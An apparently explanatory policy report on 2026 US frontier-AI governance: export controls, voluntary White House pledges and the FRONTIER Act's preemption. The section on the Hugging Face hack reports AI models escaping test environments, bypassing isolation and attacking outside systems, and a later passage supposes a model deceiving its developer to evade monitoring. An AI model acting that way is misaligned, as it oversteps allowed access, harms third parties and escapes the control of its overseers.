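CAISI tested GPT-5.6 further, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light", and OpenAI released the model to the public two days later. In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official rejected the "green light" description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rest entirely with the companies.

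Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks, without listing them, and supported government testing if it was "understandable, fair and quick" (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). The restricted period was quick, lasting 13 days, but outsiders cannot tell whether it made the model safer because neither side has explained what changed.

### When a request becomes coercion

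The rule against informal coercion in *NRA v. Vullo* still lets officials try to persuade a company. In that case the National Rifle Association accused New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, of pressing insurers and banks to cut ties with it because of its advocacy for gun rights. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case proceed. Constitutional Law Reporter summarises the test as whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat meant to punish or suppress speech.

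Judges look at the official's words and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. Lower courts have applied such factors very differently. Lakier (2026) argues in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* that *Vullo* should end their disagreement.

The argument that OpenAI was coerced rests mostly on power and timing. Lutnick had shut down a competitor's models 12 days before his call with Altman. By Sacks's account, Anthropic had first refused a request to fix or withdraw Fable 5, so OpenAI could see what might happen if it also refused. OpenAI's remark about the "strongest path" to a broad release suggests that it expected a longer delay if it resisted.

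Nobody has produced evidence that officials threatened OpenAI. The company described its cooperation as voluntary and had begun discussing the model with officials before the order against Anthropic. A judge would want messages or testimony showing that someone linked the request for cooperation to export controls.

Even proof of a threat might not be enough under *Vullo*, because the threat must be aimed at speech. Encryption researchers fought export controls on similar grounds in the 1990s, and in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. But OpenAI was selling access to a model, not publishing its code, and officials were worried about hacking rather than opinions. A developer would have a much stronger case if officials asked it to change a model's political answers before release.

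A developer that won a First Amendment suit might not receive compensation. After the Supreme Court's decision, an appeals court gave Vullo qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law (Gun Owners Foundation's *NRA v. Vullo*). A developer could still ask for an injunction, but it would be suing officials whose cooperation it wants for its next release. OpenAI may well have acted under pressure, but the public evidence does not show a First Amendment violation.

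### Whether the United States now licenses frontier models

Critics say these episodes created a licensing system without a statute. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, calls it "informal" licensing, and Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls it a "backdoor licensing regime". The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. In this view, the order against Anthropic is a standing threat to every developer invited to join the voluntary review.

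An ordinary licensing system requires permission in advance, punishes those who go ahead without it, and applies known criteria to everyone in the same position. The two cases only partly fit this description.

| | Anthropic, 12–30 June | OpenAI, 26 June–9 July |
|---|---|---|
| Permission in advance | Legally required for every foreign user | Officials approved the first customers; the White House denies that permission was needed |
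| Penalty for going ahead | Criminal and civil penalties | None known |
| Published criteria | None | None |
| Same rule for similar models | No; the letter named two models | No; officials made a request to one company |

Anthropic faced an improvised licence requirement. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, so the White House official was right about the law. But the government approved individual customers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies alone decided the scope of the release. "De facto licensing" is a fair description of those few weeks.

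Whether the threat still applies is less clear. Commerce has lifted the controls, and no developer is publicly known to have held back a model since July because officials objected, though the secrecy of the August framework makes such a case hard to detect. The Center for American Progress is right that a threat can work without anyone repeating it, but that depends on what developers fear, and none has publicly said that it delayed a release for that reason.

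The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It mainly objects that one president can decide in secret who gets a powerful model first. It imagines officials letting one political party use a new model before an election and excluding the other. Nothing like this has happened, but no published rule would prevent it.

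### An earlier mandate built on an old statute

President Biden had also used an old statute to regulate frontier AI, in a more limited way. His October 2023 executive order invoked the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that Hegseth later threatened to use against Anthropic. The order directed the Commerce Department to require companies to report their training plans, how they protected model weights, and the results of safety tests. The requirement applied to companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that California later adopted. The threshold was much lower for models trained mainly on biological data.

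The duty applied equally to every company above a published threshold, and it gave officials no power to stop a release. Critics still disputed its legal basis, arguing that Congress had passed the Defense Production Act to prepare industry for war, not to supervise commercial software. No court decided the question, because Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Roytburg and Nolan recall that his administration called the reporting requirement overly burdensome. In September 2024, Commerce had proposed a rule for quarterly reports, but it never finished the rule.

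Seventeen months after the repeal, the same administration imposed a far heavier burden on one company. But the old reporting duty might not have prevented the June dispute. Anthropic says the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, so officials already knew a lot about the model. They had no agreed way to decide how serious a flaw had to be before they acted.

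### What speed and force cost

The Commerce Department got a model off the market within hours, which neither CAISI nor California could have done. If Fable 5 had given thousands of criminals the ability to shut down hospitals, even a few days' delay for consultation could have been disastrous. The pressure also led to a safeguard against the reported bypass in less than three weeks. But if weaker models could do the same things, as Anthropic found, blocking those capabilities in Fable 5 did little for security.

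Whether the benefits of an order like this outweigh its harms depends on the standard behind it. Hoefer distinguishes two standards, and Lutnick never said which he was using. Officials could restrict a model only if it adds materially to what attackers can already do, or they could restrict any model with a sensitive capability, however common. The first standard avoids pointless bans but requires detailed knowledge of rival models, and by the time officials are certain of the added danger, it may be too late to contain it. The second is easier to administer but could cover nearly every frontier model.

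Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies are drafting a scale that could help. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it assists, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The bypass that led to the June order would presumably score low on the first criterion. Companies benefit from low scores, so CAISI or another independent body should check them.

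The process was poor even for an emergency. Sacks's account suggests that Anthropic had some informal warning, but the letter did not explain the danger or say what the company had to do to end the controls. The House members asked for both. Urgency can justify acting before a hearing, but it doesn't explain why officials had still given no public reasons when they lifted the controls 18 days later.

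Whether the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI equally is harder to judge. Anthropic said GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities, yet that model stayed on sale. Defense Secretary Hegseth also celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to exclude Anthropic. Both facts made it easy to suspect retaliation. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks later suggest that officials were also worried about the technology. Even so, OpenAI received a request and kept about 20 customers, while Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties and lost all its customers for both models.

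The ban on foreign staff worked against the order's purpose. Rozenshtein warned that it might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw, and that lasting restrictions would make it hard for American developers to recruit abroad. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees only after two weeks, and only for Mythos 5.

Foreign governments learned how quickly they could lose access. Britain's AI Security Institute was evaluating the models when the order cut it off. The EU had just secured an offer of access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Companies that build products on American models now have to plan for the same risk. One precaution is to keep a copy of an open-weight model, which the US government cannot switch off. Many of the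 best open-weight models are Chinese.

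## Public safety pledges signed at the White House

Developers have made public safety pledges at the White House, first to President Biden in July 2023 and then to President Trump in September 2026. Neither pledge carries a penalty for breaking it. Researchers have checked what companies did to keep the first, which gives some idea of what to expect from the second.

### What companies promised in 2023

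Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign, according to ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple in July 2024.

The companies made eight promises. They would have internal and external testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour from their models (red-teaming), share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect unreleased model weights, and reward people who reported flaws. They would also label AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

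The first seven signatories limited the pledge to models more powerful than any then available, so it did not cover GPT-4 and its contemporaries. The companies intended to keep the pledge until regulation covering the same issues took effect, but Congress has not passed any.

### How well they kept the promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories. It divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, using what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

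The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws, at 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements.

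The highest score, 92% for labelling AI-generated content, is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84%.

A company with a low score may still have kept its promises, because the researchers counted only what companies had disclosed, and just one of the eight promises required them to publish anything. Companies also have good reasons not to disclose their security measures. Meta scored zero on protecting model weights, but it was giving away the weights of its main models at the time and so had less to protect.

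High scores are ambiguous too, because OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without signing. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges define what counts as keeping them, and suggest that companies report after six months on what they did. Companies could also explain in these reports what they would not have done without the pledge.

### The Hugging Face hack and the calls to slow down

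In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts that the models hacked the systems surrounding the test, escaped and attacked Hugging Face. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and had reported the attack to law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

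The immediate damage was limited. Booth points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

OpenAI first treated the hack mainly as a security failure. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company now attributes it to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", meaning they pursued their assigned tasks by methods OpenAI did not want. A highly capable research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible. In August, the company disclosed that this model had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

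Other companies had similar problems to OpenAI's. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September for the whole industry to slow down, and Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI backed the call. Amodei and Musk were among the executives who signed Trump's accord later that month, but none of its four points commits anyone to slowing down.

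### The four points of the Joint Commitment

Trump signed the accord on 29 September with Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Amodei and Musk. The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but Trump published it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*). Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the 2023 pledges, did not sign the accord.

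Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company should:

1. run "robust internal controls" that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking other systems;
2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
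3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work as intended;
4. set up an independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes what they find.

This closely resembles how large companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee of the board. But financial auditors apply published accounting standards and answer to a regulator, and American executives can go to prison for knowingly certifying false accounts. The AI accord has no equivalent. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but until then each company decides what its controls should achieve, and its auditor checks whether they achieve it. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 have a similar weakness.

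The board committee may also be less independent than it sounds. At Meta, for instance, Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes and can replace directors who displease him.

The accord addresses the danger that the Hugging Face hack exposed. Its first point applies during training as well as after release, and its wording on hacking makes no exception for internal models, which California's law and the voluntary federal review both handle poorly. An auditor who tested OpenAI's isolation mechanism in the spring might have found the weakness before the models did.

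| | 2023 commitments | 2026 Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | 6 |
| Main subject | Testing, security, disclosure and research | How a company checks its own safety controls |
| Outside scrutiny | External red-teaming | Independent auditor or evaluator |
| Role for the board | None | Independent committee |
| Publication | Capabilities, limits and safety tests | Not among the four points |
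| Penalty for breach | None | None |

Deutscher notes that the signatories had already adopted several of these practices, and leading developers certainly had internal controls. The outside audit and the board committee are more likely to change what a company does. Five of the six signatories also signed in 2023, and their scores in the study by Wang and colleagues average 71%, well above the overall average. Even so, more than a quarter of the indicators, on average, lack public evidence for these companies.

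### What Trump meant by "morally binding"

Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He meant that the companies had given their word and should police themselves. The accord creates no legal requirements, and the White House announced no way of enforcing it.

Trump's reason was partly practical. He told reporters that it is "very hard" for outsiders to get into these models because they are so complex, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. He expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to "nab" anyone who used the models for harm. But the accord calls for outside auditors to examine developers' controls, and CAISI's staff have found flaws in products that their makers had missed. The models' complexity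 is therefore a good reason to employ specialists rather than leave the job to the companies.

Catching people who misuse AI would not have helped with the Hugging Face hack either. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

### After the signing

The four points set no deadlines and do not require a company to announce that it has hired an auditor or formed a committee. A signatory could therefore have done all or none of this by December without having to tell the public.

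Listed companies must describe in their annual proxy statements how their boards oversee risk. The next statements from Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company, due in spring 2027, may show whether the companies have set up the promised committees. OpenAI is not listed, so outsiders may have to rely on what it chooses to publish.

The government followed up more quickly. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force does not replace the board committees.

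Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft have signed another pledge, the Dumfries House Principles, whose ten statements on responsible development grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

### How a pledge could acquire legal force

Consumer-protection law offers the most direct way to enforce the pledges. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice if the promise would mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It has used this power against companies that violated their own privacy policies, including Facebook, which settled in 2011 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking the resulting order. However, a first offence usually leads to an order rather than a fine, and Duball noticed that Trump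 left the commission off his list of enforcers.

State attorneys general can bring similar cases. California's suit against OpenAI alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards. A developer might reply that it made its promises to a president, not to customers. But in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court held that a company's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech, and so could be subject to the state's false advertising laws. Nike later settled. The accord's wording also helps a plaintiff, since the signatories say they want to build "trust with customers and the public".

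Some of the promises would be much easier to enforce than others. It is easy to establish whether a company has an outside auditor, but lawyers could argue for years about whether its controls were "robust". Even the clearer promises have no deadline, so a company can say it is still working on them until it claims to have finished. A large developer could remove most of this doubt by copying the four points into the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to follow.

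Securities law applies when a company tells investors something false and important. In 2019, a dam owned by the Brazilian mining company Vale collapsed and killed 270 people. The Securities and Exchange Commission accused Vale of misleading investors beforehand about the safety of its dams, partly by obtaining unreliable stability certificates, and Vale paid $55.9 million to settle. An AI developer that advertised a clean safety audit while hiding serious failures from the auditor would risk a similar case.

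Anthropic is especially exposed to investor lawsuits because it has filed to sell shares to the public. Investors who buy in a public offering can sue over a false statement in the offering documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic's prospectus warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of catastrophic risks from its technology. Such warnings make it harder for investors to claim later that they weren't told, but they would not excuse a false claim that a board committee existed. Securities law mainly compensates investors, so it would do little for an outside company that a model had hacked.

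That company could sue for negligence, and a court would ask whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Judges treat common industry practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for lacking working radios, though most of the industry lacked them too. A developer without an outside auditor would have to explain why it skipped a precaution that six leading companies had publicly endorsed, whether or not it had signed the accord. The injured company would still need to show that an audit would probably have prevented the harm.

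A developer that did everything in the accord could cite its compliance as a defence in court. If the audits turn out to be superficial, the accord might make it harder for victims to win lawsuits.

The litigation over the Hugging Face hack will not settle much of this. Delangue decided not to sue OpenAI and instead asked it for complete records of what its models did and $100 million worth of computing power (TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026)). The suits that California and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed against OpenAI concern events before the accord.

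### Whether pledges lead to law or delay it

Defenders value pledges for their speed. Trump and the companies signed the accord ten weeks after OpenAI admitted that its models had hacked Hugging Face, whereas SB 53 took California a year. Writing for the Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considers the accord "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. The accord also doesn't delay releases or directly cost smaller developers anything.

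Pledges can establish habits that lawmakers later make compulsory. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, welcomed the first commitments partly because it hoped they would lead to binding rules (Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*). To some extent they did. Biden's order three months later required reports on safety tests, and California eventually made companies' voluntary safety frameworks a legal duty. The 2023 commitments also formally outlasted Biden's order, which Trump revoked, because nobody cancelled them. Their survival matters little, though, if nobody asks the companies to account for what they promised.

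Critics think a pledge lets politicians appear to have dealt with a problem. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Trump still opposes federal safety legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had made an earlier House report on AI policy obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility", which does not suggest that he thinks a law should follow.

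The evidence that the accord is delaying legislation is weak, because Congress was deadlocked long before September. The text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, and both Amodei and Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". Congress could make the audit and the board committee compulsory, which should require little extra work from the six signatories if they are keeping their promises. Critics would have a much stronger case if those companies then lobbied against such a requirement.

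## The House bills that join a federal mandate to preemption

Congress could make commitments like those in the White House accord compulsory. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have proposed to do this while limiting what states may require of developers. Their discussion draft, published in June 2026, proposed a broad but temporary ban on state rules. The much shorter bill they introduced in July replaced the ban with a narrower ceiling on state requirements, with no end date. In November Trahan announced a revision that would make the federal requirements a floor, leaving stricter state laws in force.

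### From the June draft to the November revision

Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June, two days after President Trump signed his order on voluntary testing. Two more members from each party joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft also covers the workforce, cybersecurity and research, but its most contested part is on frontier models. It would "elevate" the leading state laws on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers to nationwide standards, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

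In return, states would lose some of their power for three years. Section 121 would bar state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. It would not bar laws on how people use AI. But Allison Mollenkamp of CQ Roll Call reported that the ban would cover California's law on disclosing training data, which xAI is challenging in court, and part of another California law on identifying AI-generated content. Neither law is mainly about catastrophic risk.

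The same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July. The 74-page bill kept the core of the frontier rules and replaced the ban on regulating "development" with a list of three subjects that states may not regulate.

On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of what she called her updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revision changes the federal standard from a ceiling on state rules to a floor. Its exact wording will matter a great deal, because courts will need a way to decide whether a state rule is stricter than a federal one or merely different.

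| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations in training | Same |
| Safety framework | Large developers publish and follow one; Commerce may set minimum standards | Same, but Commerce must set minimum requirements within 180 days |
| Audits | Twice a year, by licensed organisations | Yearly check on compliance for large developers; assessment of adequacy at least every six months for very large ones |
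| Incident reports | To federal and state regulators | To Commerce within 72 hours; state attorneys general may ask for copies |
| Enforcement | Civil penalties and injunctions | Up to $1 million per violation per day, and injunctions |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Responsible office | Commerce Secretary, with CAISI established by statute | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
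| State laws displaced | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, for three years | "New substantive obligations" on three subjects, with no end date |

### What the July bill would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by revenue and spending. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold is a frontier developer and must report incidents and publish a transparency report with each new model. A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years. A very large one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

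Counting spending makes sense because a company can train a dangerous model years before earning much from it. SB 53 counts only revenue, so it would treat a start-up with $100 million in annual sales and $3 billion in spending as a small company. But under the House bill, a company must meet both the revenue and spending tests to be covered, so a laboratory that spends billions and sells nothing would still be exempt from the framework and audit duties.

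The framework closely resembles California's, except that Commerce would set minimum requirements and review them every year. Large developers would also need an annual outside audit of whether they follow their framework, much like the one Illinois will require from 2028. They would have to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

The bill is stricter with very large developers, which would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by Commerce, to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. No state law requires this. The assessors would see unredacted records and examine both internal use of models and public releases. If they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. For lesser problems they would recommend fixes, and the developer would have to tell Commerce what it planned to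 do. The bill itself does not require the developer to follow the recommendations, but Commerce could write rules that do.

The bill also sets a loose standard for safeguards, which are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, for example, has an expected cost of $1 billion. If its expected benefits were $5 billion, it would seem to pass, even if a $10 million safeguard could have halved the risk. A better test would also depend on whether the developer had skipped a precaution that was worth its cost.

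The bill's incident-reporting requirement improves on state law. California and New York count a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, while the bill counts any "loss of control of such model". Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack, but the deadline would have started only once OpenAI learned of it, as under state law.

State attorneys general could sue for federal penalties, but they would first have to opt in under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write. If the Under Secretary never wrote them, a developer could argue that no state had a right to sue.

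### The emergency power

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, including one that its developer uses only internally. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Unless the danger was too urgent to wait, the developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem. Violators could face penalties of $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face ten years in prison.

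Anthropic would have been better off in June under this procedure than under the export-control letter. The Secretary would have had to describe the danger, state what would end the order, and send Congress a copy within three days. But Anthropic could not have gotten a quick court ruling on the evidence. Courts could have heard only constitutional claims until the Secretary issued a final order, and the export controls on Anthropic's models lasted only 18 days.

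Officials could not use any other law to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. They might try to get around this by giving a different reason, such as the danger that a foreign intelligence service would gain access. The developer would then have to show that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

### What each side gets from a ceiling

The sponsors present the bill as a trade. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, quotes Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, who wants "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards" instead of a fifty-state patchwork. Obernolte promised developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The public would get mandatory audits and a regulator with access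 to the results.

National coverage would add less than it seems, because California's law already applies to nearly every leading American developer. The public would gain mainly from stronger duties. Developers would not gain much from uniformity at first either, because the three state frontier laws are so similar. A federal ceiling would mostly protect them from laws that other states might pass later.

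That insurance may be very valuable to a developer planning years ahead, and it gives supporters of regulation something to bargain with. Developers have less reason to accept licensed assessors and daily fines if states can add their own requirements anyway.

### What "new substantive obligations" means

The July preemption clause forbids states to "adopt or enforce" any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. It applies to transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits and verification, and incident reporting. Whether the existing state laws survive could depend on the word "new."

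The FRONTIER Act might preempt only obligations that a state creates after the federal law passes. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the bill as stopping states from "passing new laws" on the subjects it covers. On that reading, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law would stay in force.

The sponsors, however, intend the clause to cover those three laws, which the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names as its targets. The clause gives this view some support because it bans enforcing state requirements as well as adopting them.

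"New" could also mean anything beyond what federal law already requires. States could then keep duties that match the federal ones and punish violations themselves, as courts have allowed under some older preemption clauses. This is probably the best reading, because it gives effect to both "new" and "enforce." But it would preserve more state laws than the sponsors seem to want. Congress could avoid years of litigation by deleting "new" or naming the laws it wants to displace.

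### What would survive for one developer

A company with $20 billion in annual revenue that has spent $30 billion on AI over three years would have to obey both SB 53 and the RAISE Act in 2027. The table uses the sponsors' reading of the July clause.

| State duty | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Probably suspended for three years; federal duty applies | Void; federal duty applies within a year |
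| Publish a report with each new model | Unclear, since release is not obviously "development" | Void; federal report replaces it |
| Report critical incidents | Probably suspended; states receive reports under federal law | Void; federal 72-hour rule replaces it |
| Send California summaries of risk from internal use | Probably suspended | Void; summaries go to Commerce |
| Register with New York and pay a fee | Unclear | Probably void; federal registration replaces it |
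| Protect whistleblowers, in California | Unclear; federal protection applies | Probably survives; no federal protection |
| Obey general consumer-protection and nuisance law | Survives | Survives |

The November revision would preserve each of these duties that is stricter than its federal counterpart. If the revision keeps the July bill's 72-hour deadline, California's 15-day reporting deadline would have little effect, because a report filed within 72 hours could meet both.

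The July bill probably wouldn't preempt California's whistleblower rules, because it preempts rules about what a developer discloses, not what its employees do. A company might still challenge California's requirement that it send monthly updates to employees who raise concerns, since the preemption clause covers disclosures to any "other person".

Attorney General Rob Bonta could continue his suit against OpenAI, because the bill does not preempt general laws that do not target AI developers, but he could no longer base an Unfair Competition Law claim on parts of SB 53 that federal law had displaced.

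A smaller company could end up with fewer duties than it has now. A company with $600 million in annual revenue and $900 million in AI spending over three years counts as large in California but not under the July bill. At the chip prices used earlier for California, it could easily afford a training run above the threshold. Under the bill, it would lose its state duty to publish a safety framework and gain no federal one. A federal ceiling therefore lowers the standard for companies like this, while a federal floor would avoid the problem by leaving the state duty in place.

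### Losing state rules before federal ones begin

The July preemption clause would take effect as soon as the bill became law. If that happened on 1 March 2027, California and New York would, on the sponsors' reading, lose their incident-reporting rules that day. Commerce would have until 28 August to build the system developers would use to send federal reports. Developers would have until 1 March 2028 to publish a federal framework and hire a compliance auditor. The tougher assessments could begin as late as a year after Commerce licensed the first organisation able to do them, and would never begin if it licensed none.

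Developers would immediately have two federal duties, to publish a report with each new model and to tell law enforcement within 24 hours about an incident that put lives in imminent danger. But if a model deceived its developer in April 2027 to escape monitoring, the developer might have no duty to tell any government, even if the episode showed a much greater catastrophic risk.

The federal deadlines may also slip. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to finish three sets of rules, each with public notice and comment, and the office responsible for them does not yet exist. According to the LessWrong post on the office, a single line in the bill's definitions creates it. The bill funds the office only through fees that cover the cost of registering developers. The June draft, by contrast, included $100 million in its plans for CAISI, as Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate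 AI* (2026) reports. Commerce's lateness with its list of onerous state AI laws is another reason to doubt that the deadlines would be met.

Congress could close the gap by adding one sentence that keeps each state duty in force until the matching federal duty begins. This would add little burden for developers, since they already comply with the state laws.

### Whether the ceiling would freeze a weak standard

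The June draft's ban would have expired after three years, so states could have acted again if the federal rules proved too weak. The July bill displaces fewer laws but has no expiry date. Commerce can tighten the minimum requirements for frameworks without going back to Congress, which reduces the risk that they become outdated.

The Under Secretary may raise, but not lower, the amounts of computation, revenue and spending that bring a developer under the law. If better methods let developers train dangerous models with 3 × 10^25 operations, the new office could not cover them. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate a model below its threshold if the model is capable enough.

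States may not be able to fill that gap. The incident-reporting part of the preemption clause refers to "an AI model", not a frontier model. The developer of a small biology model could argue that no state may require it to report the theft of its weights, even though the federal duty would not apply to that developer. A court might reject that argument because the clause's heading refers to "frontier AI". State rules on transparency and audits for smaller models have a better chance of surviving preemption, because the bill defines catastrophic risk as something that frontier models cause.

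### Disputes over "development"

The June draft would have left courts to decide what counts as developing a model and what counts as using it. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* lists training requirements and model evaluation standards among the development rules the draft would displace. Many state rules fall between development and use. For example, a state might require a company to test a hiring model for bias before selling it. The test happens during development, but it is meant to protect people when employers use the model.

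Under a broad reading of the preemption, companies could have been freed from state anti-discrimination rules in exchange for accepting federal duties on different subjects, namely weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

The July bill avoids most of this problem by tying preemption to catastrophic risk and incident reporting. It also expressly preserves state rules on child safety, state purchasing, and the use of AI under consumer, privacy and civil rights laws. One of these exceptions applies only if the state does not impose duties on developers for "model development, training, evaluation, or release", so someone could raise the old argument again. That argument should be weak, because a hiring-bias test falls under none of the three preempted subjects and so needs no exception.

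### How supporters and opponents responded

Labour unions and consumer advocates objected to the June draft, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry groups also opposed the draft, though the newspaper considered it the best chance yet for significant federal action. Axios noted that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

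In November 2025, 36 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress not to bar states from regulating AI. The July bill addresses part of their objection by preserving most other state AI laws and offering attorneys general a role in enforcement, but it gives states no role in deciding what the federal rules require.

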